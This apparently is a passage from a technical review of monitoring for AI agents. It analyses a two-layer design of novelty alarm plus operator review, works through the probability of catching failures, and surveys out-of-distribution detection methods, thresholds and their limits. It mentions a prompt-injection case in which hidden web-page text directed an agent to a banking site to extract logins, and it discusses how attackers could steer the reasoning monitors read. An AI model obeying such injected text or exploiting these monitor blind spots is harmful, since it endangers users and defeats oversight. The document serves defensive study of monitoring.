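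Flehmig and colleagues derived this conceptual design from an exploratory literature review. Although they write only that the framework "currently lacks extensive empirical validation", they report no experiments at all. They name experiments as the next step but appear not to have published any since.

### What the assumptions leave out

The argument for the design rests on the assumptions listed in the previous section, each of which excludes a group of failures. Assuming perfect reliability before deployment excludes mistakes on familiar inputs, which greatly affect the calculations below.

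The assumption of sound infrastructure excludes faults in hardware, software dependencies and the interfaces between programs. One example is a pressure sensor that freezes at a normal value, whose readings a novelty detector would probably accept as ordinary. Such faults may be common. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) claims that most agentic systems enter production only partly integrated, and that integration defects cause more of their failures than errors on individual tasks do. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly coped with failing tools, but a tool that returns an error message is easier to handle than one that returns a wrong number in the right format. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds that corrupted memory, new tool versions and changed data formats accumulate while an agent is in use. Some of these changes would set off a novelty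 alarm, so the assumption also excludes cases in which the design might help.

Excluding attackers removes inputs written to mislead the agent. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which instructions hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to the user's banking site to extract login details. An attacker can phrase such instructions as ordinary text, which leaves few unusual features for a novelty detector to pick up. The attacker can also try to influence the reasoning that the operator will read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists vulnerability to attack among the main weaknesses of monitors in general.

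Finally, task success alone does not measure how the agent reached its goal or what it sacrificed to get there. A hydrogen agent that stopped refuelling at every small change in pressure might prevent every leak and score perfectly, but it would interrupt refuelling too often for any port to keep using it. Flehmig and colleagues chose task success because it is easy to interpret, and they acknowledge that adding measures such as efficiency would change which challenges they found.

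### The chance of catching a failure

For this monitor to stop a failure in the way its designers intend, three things have to happen in order. The detector raises an alarm (*A*), the explanation reveals that something is wrong (*E*), and the operator intervenes in time (*I*). If *F* stands for a failure that will happen unless someone intervenes, the chance of catching it is

P(caught | *F*) = P(*A* | *F*) × P(*E* | *F*, *A*) × P(*I* | *F*, *A*, *E*).

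Flehmig and colleagues don't give this formula, but it follows from the order of their steps. The formula does not require the three events to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the events before it. Other researchers divide the problem similarly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, has separate categories for undetected failures and failed interventions.

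Suppose each factor is 0.7. Of 100 failures, 70 raise an alarm, 49 of those come with an explanation that exposes the problem, and the operator stops about 34 of those. This value and those in the other rows of the table are hypothetical.

| Alarm | Explanation | Operator | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 91% |

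If one part worked perfectly and the other two still worked 70% of the time, the design would miss more than half of the failures. To catch 90% of failures, each part has to work about 97% of the time.

A value of 0.7 for the first factor is at least plausible. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a monitor that detected 71% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. But that monitor tracks the agent's steps instead of the novelty of its inputs, and three of the four models tested were small.

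The formula may also underestimate how many failures operators catch, because a cautious operator might interrupt the agent even when the explanation looks fine. If she did so after every alarm, and always in time, the monitor in the first row would catch 70% of failures. It could not catch more, since nobody looks at a case without an alarm. An explanation therefore cannot increase the number of failures caught beyond what stopping at every alarm would achieve. It lets the operator allow harmless cases to go ahead, but she will sometimes let a failure through because the explanation is convincing but wrong.

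### Failures on familiar inputs

The transparency layer starts only after an alarm. If an agent fails on a familiar input and the detector works as intended, P(*A* | *F*) is zero, so the whole product is zero regardless of how good the explanation would have been or how alert the operator is. Suppose the refund agent receives an ordinary request and subtracts the wrong price. Its chain of thought may show the error clearly, but no alarm prompts the operator to read it.

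If half of all failures happen on familiar inputs, and the three factors are each 0.7 for the rest, the monitor catches about 17% of failures overall. With a perfect detector, perfect explanations and a perfect operator, it would still catch only 50%. False alarms would raise these figures slightly, because a detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs at random would send 5% of the failures on familiar inputs to the second layer.

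Flehmig and colleagues could answer that a failure usually soon produces unfamiliar data, as when the agent opens the wrong order. If the shop treats tool results as another data stream, a detector on that stream might raise the alarm before any money moves. It would not catch the subtraction error, because every input in that run is ordinary.

### Watching actions and scaling scrutiny to the stakes

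A monitor can instead watch what the agent does. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, proposed this in September 2025 in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a human. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on three factors.

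| Factor | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure would be | Handling sensitive financial data; tasks that affect someone's health or safety | Scheduling; summarising text |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo the action | Making payments; deleting data; sending messages | Working in an isolated test environment |
| Affordances: what the agent's architecture enables it to do | Choosing and combining tools freely; memory that lasts between sessions | Fixed tools and workflows |

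The report recommends layering checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure. The refund agent would get little scrutiny when it looks up an order and much more when it issues a refund. A check before each refund would examine the one with the subtraction error, even though the request was ordinary. The check might still miss the mistake, but the first factor would no longer be zero just because the input was familiar.

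Someone has to decide in advance which actions are hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared set of reversibility classes that developers would assign to an agent's tool calls, with separate treatment for actions that disclose information. A shop can often restock a bottle it sent by mistake, but it can't undo showing a customer someone else's address.

The hydrogen agent's most dangerous failure is to do nothing, and a monitor that checks individual actions would miss it because there is no action to check. A novelty alarm on the pressure sensor could still go off. Checks across a series of steps might also detect the missing response, but only if someone had specified what the agent should have done by then.

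*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested a monitor of this general type, with AI models as supervisors instead of people. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was complete, the supervisor could let the action through or, at most once per run, replace it with another. It did not know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the five supervisors, was among the best at diagnosing finished runs that it knew had failed, but the worst at live supervision. Its live score was 14.5 percentage points below its diagnostic score on the same runs. Some loss is natural, since a live supervisor has seen only part of the run and can intervene only at certain points. A gap this large is still a reason to measure the second and third factors of the formula separately, because a supervisor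 that explains failures well afterwards may not intervene well before they happen. The study covered only 87 runs, and the failures among them were ones the agents made repeatedly, so the ranking of supervisors may not hold elsewhere.

Those runs had 17 checkpoints on average. A human approving each one would make 17,000 decisions per thousand tasks, so stakes-based monitoring also needs automation, which again adds the cost of running a second system. The necessary data may also be missing, since a later Partnership on AI report found that the software frameworks developers use to build agents do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

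Srikumar, the 2025 report's lead author, and Nguyen recommend concentrating on the riskiest uses. They cite Anthropic, which cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share it flags. The two-layer design works the same way, with the novelty alarm as the first check. However, the second stage never examines failures that the first one misses.

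## How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

In the two-layer design, the operator sees only the cases that raise a novelty alarm. To build the detector, the developer starts with a reference set, such as last year's photographs of returned goods, and chooses a formula or model that gives higher scores to less familiar inputs. The developer usually sets the alarm threshold by scoring other familiar inputs that were not used to build the detector.

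Most research on out-of-distribution detection studies how to score an input, and most of that research uses image classifiers. The shop's classifier is therefore a better first example than its refund agent. Suppose the classifier has three labels, "intact", "damaged" and "wrong item", and a customer uploads a picture of her cat.

### Scores from a classifier's output

A classifier's last layer produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(*f*ᵢ) by the sum of all *k* exponentials. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score, which uses only the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A low MSP suggests that the input is out-of-distribution, so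 the detector can use 1 − MSP as its score. This relies on the classifier spreading its probability more evenly for the cat, which fits none of the three labels, than for a bottle. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was hard to beat.

The energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses the logits themselves:

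*E*(*x*) = −ln(exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*ₖ)).

The energy is very negative when there is strong evidence for at least one label, and higher when the evidence for every label is weak, which makes the input more suspect. Three invented photographs illustrate how the scores compare.

| Photograph | Logits | Sum of exponentials | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 0 | 407.1 | 0.99 | −6.0 |
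| B | 2, 1.5, 1 | 14.6 | 0.51 | −2.7 |
| C | 3, −2, −3 | 20.3 | 0.99 | −3.0 |

B is less familiar than A by both scores, but C is less familiar than A only by energy. C's logits are each three lower than A's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so C has the same MSP as A, but its energy is much closer to B's. Liu and colleagues give a real example, in which a familiar image and a picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. For a classifier trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, they set each threshold to let 95% of familiar images pass. With energy instead of MSP, the share of novel images that also passed fell by 18 percentage points on average.

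Softmax can also produce high probabilities for meaningless inputs, because the exponential function magnifies small differences between logits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so MSP still separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90. A probability can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when it is far too high to take literally.

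### Distance from familiar data

Other scores use a network's features, the list of numbers *z* that one of its inner layers computes from the input. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far *z* lies from the average features of each label, taking into account how the features normally vary together. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, credit its use for monitoring neural networks to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues. With μ꜀ as the average for label *c* and Σ as the covariance matrix, which records the features' variances and correlations, the score is

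*s*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*z* − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ꜀).

Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis scores are about 4 and 80, because the two features usually rise and fall together and the second point breaks that pattern. If the hydrogen agent's operators applied the same formula to pressure and flow jointly, it could catch falling pressure behind a closed valve.

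The formula assumes that each label's features form one roughly elliptical cloud. If the shop photographs half of its bottles in daylight and half under lamps, they may form two clouds, and the average then lies in the empty space between them. An input there would have a Mahalanobis score of 0 although it resembles no photograph in the reference set. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score is the distance from the input's features to the *k*-th closest example in the reference set:

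*s*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖.

Choosing a *k* above 1 prevents a single stray example from making every input near it seem familiar. The method requires no labels or assumptions about the shape of the data, but the developer has to store the reference features and search them for every input.

### Reconstruction and comparison with text

A detector can also work independently of the model it monitors. Reconstruction methods train a second model to reproduce familiar inputs and use its error as the score, *s*(*x*) = *d*(*x*, *x̂*), where *x̂* is the reconstruction and *d* a measure of difference. For agents that process images, Flehmig and colleagues suggest "Lift, Map, Detect", which uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on familiar images. The detector hides part of the new image, which "lifts" it away from the set of familiar images. The diffusion model fills in the hidden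 part, which maps the image back towards that set, and the detector compares the result with the original. A model trained only on images of returned goods would probably fill in part of a bottle more accurately than part of a cat. Running a diffusion model on every input takes much longer than computing an energy score.

Zero-shot detection requires no training on familiar images. It uses an image-text model such as CLIP, which converts pictures and phrases into vectors so that a picture lies close to phrases that describe it. The developer lists phrases for familiar things ("a water bottle", "a pet bed") and for unfamiliar ones ("a cat", "a street"). If cos(*v*, *t*) is the similarity between the picture's vector *v* and a phrase's vector *t*, a typical familiarity score is

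Σ exp(cos(*v*, *t*)/*T*) over familiar phrases ÷ Σ exp(cos(*v*, *t*)/*T*) over all phrases,

and the alarm goes off when familiarity is low. The constant *T* controls how strongly small differences count. With one phrase of each kind, similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 and *T* = 0.01, familiarity is 0.95. In the variant that Flehmig and colleagues describe, a language model helps to derive the familiar concepts and an automated search supplies the unfamiliar ones. The result depends on these lists, and phrases may describe a cat better than they describe an odd pattern in a pressure signal.

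| Method | Access to the monitored model | Data needed to compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Output probabilities | None |
| Energy | Logits | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | Familiar inputs with labels |
| Nearest neighbour | Internal features | Familiar inputs |
| Reconstruction | None | Familiar inputs, to train a second model |
| Zero-shot | None | Phrases for familiar and unfamiliar things |

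All six scores also need some familiar inputs to set the threshold. A company that uses a language model through an API returning only text can't compute the first four scores on that model. It could take features from a separate model, although text and sequences of actions raise further difficulties.

### Setting the threshold

A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but Dang and colleagues point out that the developer can't determine the threshold from the AUROC. According to *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the usual rule is to choose a threshold that lets a high share of familiar inputs pass, such as 95%.

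Conformal p-values make this rule precise. The developer sets aside *n* familiar inputs, the calibration set, and computes their scores. For a new input with score *s*, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least *s*) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose the shop has 99 calibration photographs and two of them score at least as high as the cat. Then *p* = 3/100 = 0.03, and a detector that raises an alarm at *p* ≤ 0.05 flags the cat. If the new photograph were familiar, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top five and be flagged at most 5% of the time. The calibration set must be large enough for *p* to reach 0.05. With ten photographs, *p* can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, so the detector can't flag anything.

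The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and a new familiar input could swap places without changing the probabilities. Exchangeability fails if the shop calibrates in summer and sells different goods in winter, or if it also used the calibration photographs to train the detector. The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. With any one set of 99, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%, while with a set of 999 it would usually be within a percentage point of 5%.

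The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed novel inputs. A random score would also satisfy it, and would catch 5% of novel inputs.

A developer who has examples of what can go wrong might instead choose the threshold that best separates them from normal cases. Dang and colleagues tried this with 24 monitors for image classifiers, nine kinds of threat (new classes, altered images and attacks) and four ways of assembling the tuning data. They first maximised F1, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, the monitor rejected every input at the chosen threshold. F1 doesn't count the correct predictions a monitor lets through, so if 80% of the tuning examples are errors, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.89. The researchers then tried balancing the data, and also tried a measure that falls to zero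 when the monitor flags every correct prediction.

More fundamentally, Dang and colleagues also object to tuning a monitor on the same threats used to evaluate it. A monitor is supposed to catch threats that nobody foresaw, so results obtained this way overstate its performance. Developers who had examples of a threat would normally add them to the training data anyway.

### Odd readings and gradual drift in sensor data

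Each reading from the hydrogen agent's pressure sensor depends on the ones before it. A pressure that is normal during refuelling may be abnormal a minute after refuelling ends. Detectors for such data therefore score a window of recent readings, or predict the next reading and score the error. If *r*ₜ is the reading at time *t*, *r̂*ₜ the prediction and σ the usual size of the error, the standardised error is *e*ₜ = (*r*ₜ − *r̂*ₜ)/σ. Exchangeability is doubtful here, since one cold afternoon can shift hundreds of readings in the same direction and cause a burst of false alarms.

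A single odd reading and a gradual drift need different rules. An alarm that goes off whenever *e*ₜ exceeds 3 catches a sudden spike of 4 immediately. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the sensor starts to read one standard deviation too high, each reading has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, so detection takes 44 readings on average.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, finds the drift faster by adding up small deviations:

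*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − 0.5), with an alarm when *C*ₜ exceeds 5.

Under normal conditions the sum keeps falling back to zero. If the sensor shifts by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading and raises an alarm after about ten readings. An isolated spike of 4 standard deviations adds only 3.5 to the sum, so it may not raise an alarm. Both rules give a false alarm less than once in 700 readings, so an operator could reasonably run them side by side.

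Customer messages drift too. If requests in Portuguese rise from 1% to 10%, no individual request is stranger than before, but the shop's reference set no longer represents its customers. Conformal p-values can reveal this change. For familiar inputs they spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 100 of the last 200 should fall below 0.5. If 130 do, the inputs have almost certainly shifted, even if none raised an alarm. Regularly replacing the reference set with recent data keeps false alarms down, but it can hide a slow drift because each new set already contains part of the change.

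Flehmig and colleagues concede that their view of drift may miss concept drift, in which the correct response changes over time. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, customers may keep sending the same requests, and a detector that receives only those requests cannot detect the change.

### Results on easy and hard shifts

OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for image detectors, separates hard shifts (near-OOD) from easy ones (far-OOD). *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD images as closer to the familiar classes in meaning or appearance, and far-OOD images as more clearly different. For the shop, a counterfeit of its own bottle would be near-OOD and the cat would be far-OOD.

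*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports results for three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. MSP had an AUROC of 0.74–0.77 on near-OOD images and 0.85–0.86 on far-OOD images. The paper's method, which adds a second signal to MSP, raised these to 0.78–0.80 and 0.88–0.90.

Detectors based on image-text models also perform better on easier tests. The one in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached 0.97 on images of textures but 0.84 on NINCO, a set of images that people selected to be difficult. In an easy test, where the familiar data were CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, it separated handwritten digits from them perfectly.

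The AUROC values don't show how many errors remain at a usable threshold, so papers also report FPR95. Depending on the paper's convention, this is either the share of novel images the detector misses when it passes 95% of familiar ones, or the share of familiar images it flags when it catches 95% of novel ones. For MSP on the three networks, FPR95 was 66–82% on near-OOD images and about 50% on far-OOD images, which is too high under either convention for MSP to be the only safeguard.

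Part of the gap between easy and hard shifts comes from how researchers built the test. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ImageNet's 1,000 categories are too varied to sort by meaning, so the test images are divided into near and far by how difficult they are to detect. The gap still shows how widely difficulty varies, but it can't show that closeness in meaning causes the difficulty.

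Krumpl and colleagues compared their detector, PRISM, with 22 existing ones on everyday photographs, medical images and industrial inspection. They tested "extreme" shifts as well as near and far ones, so their ImageNet averages are not directly comparable with those above. The table gives average AUROC.

| Method | ImageNet | Medical images | Industrial inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
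| Energy | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Energy, which had clearly beaten MSP on CIFAR-10 in 2020, did worse than chance on ImageNet here. Its AUROC on images of wheat was 0.26, so it usually rated novel images as more familiar than familiar ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.74, but a developer without novel examples couldn't know to reverse it. Krumpl and colleagues also found that some logit-based scores got worse on the most extreme shifts, so larger shifts are not always easier to detect.

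Detectors that measure distance in feature space were more dependable, though their performance varied with the network. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on industrial images fell from 0.95 to 0.79 when researchers switched networks. Performance also depended on the choice of layer. A version that learned from examples of novel data how to weight several layers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on medical images but only 0.54 on ImageNet. PRISM combines features from shallow and deep layers before measuring distance. It uses no examples of novel data and adds less than 1% to computing time for batches of 16 or more images. Its lead over other detectors comes from its developers' own tests and needs independent confirmation.

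Researchers disagree about what a detector should flag. Flehmig and colleagues report that many detectors respond more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. A new camera in the shop's warehouse might therefore set off more alarms than a new kind of product, even though the classifier handles the new camera's pictures correctly.

### Why overlap defeats detection

The uneven results have a theoretical counterpart. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance as the data grow, whatever the novel inputs turn out to be. They count two kinds of error, wrong decisions on familiar inputs (*R*ᵢₙ) and on novel ones (*R*ₒᵤₜ), and combine them according to the share α of novel inputs:

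*R*(α) = (1 − α)*R*ᵢₙ + α*R*ₒᵤₜ.

Detection is learnable only if the lowest achievable *R*(α) equals the same weighted average of the lowest *R*ᵢₙ and the lowest *R*ₒᵤₜ. This means the detector must be able to do as well on both kinds of input together as it could on each alone.

This condition fails when familiar and novel inputs overlap. Suppose there are three kinds of refund request, A, B and C. Genuine customers, the familiar case, send A and B equally often. Thieves using stolen accounts, the novel case, send B and C equally often, and their B requests are identical to the genuine ones. A detector that flags everything makes no errors on thieves, and one that flags nothing makes none on customers, so the lowest *R*ᵢₙ and *R*ₒᵤₜ are both zero. But a single detector has to treat all B requests alike. Passing them misses half of the thieves' requests, and flagging them stops half of the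 customers' requests. When thieves send half of all requests, the lowest combined error is 25% instead of zero.

Whether it is better to flag B depends on how many thieves there are and what they send, and more data from genuine customers would reveal neither. A better formula can't distinguish identical requests, but new information might. If the detector also had each user's login location, some of the B requests would no longer look alike.

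Fang and colleagues proved that detection is unlearnable for broad classes of detector, even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. Novel inputs may lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, in gaps that a finite sample never fills. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended these results to the area under the curve, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

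*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, but shows that a gap between them is enough. If every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input, a detector can accept anything within τ of a reference example and flag the rest. This nearest-neighbour detector (*k* = 1) never accepts a novel input, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the reference set grows, although the number of examples needed may vary greatly from case to case.

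These theorems concern the worst case, so detectors can still score well on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. Benchmark designers create some of these properties themselves. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that the tests for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leave out 1,305 images whose content overlaps with the familiar categories, whereas no one filters a shop's incoming requests this way.

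### How false alarms add up

A detector monitoring an agent can raise a false alarm at many points in a single task. If it checks 50 inputs during the task, with a 5% false-alarm rate per check and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In practice, neighbouring steps share much of their content, so false alarms tend to cluster in fewer tasks. The average is still 2.5 false alarms per task, whether or not the errors are independent.

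To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole task, the false-alarm rate per check has to be about 0.1%. A conformal threshold that strict requires at least 999 calibration inputs and makes the detector much less sensitive. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs both follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches 57% of novel inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 10% at a rate of 0.1%.

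When failures are rare, a smaller share of alarms are real. Suppose 1% of tasks fail, and a monitor detects 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5% per task. Among 10,000 tasks, it flags 80 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 harmless tasks, so only 14% of the 575 alarms are real. Raising detection to 100% would increase this to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.8% would increase it to about half. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, even 80% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of 0.96, well above the near-OOD results. The example also assumes that the score tracks failure and not just novelty.

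Hendrycks and Gimpel recognised the problem with rare cases, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. When they used MSP to look for mistakes by their digit classifier, which got 1.7% of its images wrong, the AUROC was 0.97 but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.48.

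## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would stop some tasks the agent handles well and allow others the agent gets wrong. An input can be familiar or unfamiliar and the output right or wrong, which gives four cases. The table assumes that the detector always classifies inputs correctly as familiar or unfamiliar.

| Input | Output | Example | Novelty alarm | Result |
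|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | The agent refunds an ordinary return correctly | No | Correct |
| Familiar | Wrong | The agent subtracts the wrong price on an ordinary return | No | Missed failure |
| Novel | Right | A customer writes in Portuguese and gets the refund she is due | Yes | False alarm |
| Novel | Wrong | The agent treats a recalled, destroyed bottle as an ordinary return | Yes | Correct |

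A better detector cannot correct the two middle rows, because they depend on what the agent does with the input, and the detector only compares the input with the reference set.

### Out-of-model-scope detection

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the monitor's target by the model's errors instead. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output and Ω(*x*) for the correct one. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

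*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}.

Any input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect monitor flags exactly those inputs. The scope is specific to one model, so if the shop retrains its image classifier, the inputs that should trigger an alarm change, even if the reference set stays the same.

This definition also removes the need to decide where "unfamiliar" begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no obvious step at which the images become out-of-distribution, but someone who knows the true label can check whether each output is right.

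OOD and OMS detection can use the same scores and differ only in what the evaluator counts as a positive case.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a classifier fail. They used two networks per familiar dataset, for a total of 54 tests.

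The researchers first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which was possible because they knew where every image came from. In the tests with new classes, every novel image produces an error because none of the classifier's labels is correct for it. The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most of these tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. On altered and attacked images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

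The share of errors a novelty detector catches depends heavily on how common novel images are. Suppose a classifier gets 7% of familiar images wrong. If half of all images belong to new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% do, it catches about 13%.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Besides MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance, they tested Outside-the-Box, which flags features that fall outside boxes drawn around the training data's features, and versions of MSP and energy that first clip unusually strong activations. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not of novel images. The benefit of clipping was also clearest in the error tests. A developer who picks a monitor by its rank on a novelty benchmark may therefore choose one that catches fewer errors than another would.

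Other comparisons had similar results. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) tested confidence scores on all the main sources of classifier failure and found that a simple softmax score did best overall. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that existing OOD scores were poor at choosing which predictions to reject when the data shift. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat softmax-based ones at finding errors, although no score was consistently best on medical images under shift.

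### Why detectors react to harmless changes

Many test sets mix new content with a new style of image, so a high AUROC does not show which of the two the detector responded to. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, separated the two by selecting 31,807 photographs from 637 classes that are absent from ImageNet's usual 1,000 but come from the same larger collection, so the images differ in content but hardly in style. For the opposite case, they used existing sets of images that show known classes in a new style, such as sketches. The table gives the AUROC for four of their nine scores, averaged across 13 networks.

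| Score | New classes against familiar photographs | New classes against sketches of known classes | Errors against correct outputs, with photographs | Errors against correct outputs, with sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

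Every value for new classes against sketches is below 0.5, so all four scores usually ranked a sketch of a known object as stranger than a photograph of an unknown one. The networks misclassified some of the sketches, and an alarm on those would be useful. The last column accounts for this, but the two distance scores are still close to chance.

The distance scores did much better on ImageNet in tests by Krumpl and colleagues, which used different networks and images. The poor results here therefore don't show that these scores perform badly in general.

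These scores react to style because a network's activations depend on texture, scale and contrast as well as on the object. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. But one feature-based detector, which had rated the original more familiar than 99% of the new-class photographs, rated the enlarged version more familiar than only 62% of them. The researchers also ran detectors on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images and pass noisy ones, so some of their sensitivity evidently comes from simple image properties rather than from what a network has learned about objects.

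*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) varied how much the content and the style of inputs changed. Detectors did best when the content changed a lot and the style changed little.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

A new kind of object, by contrast, can leave the activations almost unchanged. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula will not solve this, because a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own labels apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two were nearly the same. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

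To test how much this limits larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the features of both familiar and novel images. A real detector could not be trained this way because it has no novel examples. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups. When it used features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a hard test was still more than five percentage points below perfect. No score based on those features could close that gap.

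Another problem with uncertainty-based scores is that they measure doubt about which label fits, not whether any label fits. A classifier can be rightly uncertain about a familiar kind of input, such as an ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, and such photographs were hard to distinguish from images of new classes (AUROC about 0.6). A classifier of cats and dogs may also confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

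Modelling the familiar data directly does not solve the problem either, because a better model of that data can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues show this with two normal distributions, which could describe a sensor's readings. Readings from the working sensor have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and faulty readings have mean 2 and the same spread. A detector based on the exact distribution of working readings flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that flags only high values reaches 0.92, but choosing it requires knowing that faults raise the readings.

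They also tested two common remedies:

- **Training the classifier to be unsure about sample outliers.** This improved detection on most tests with new classes, but accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%.
- **Adding a label for "anything else".** With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to one of its familiar classes, porcupines.

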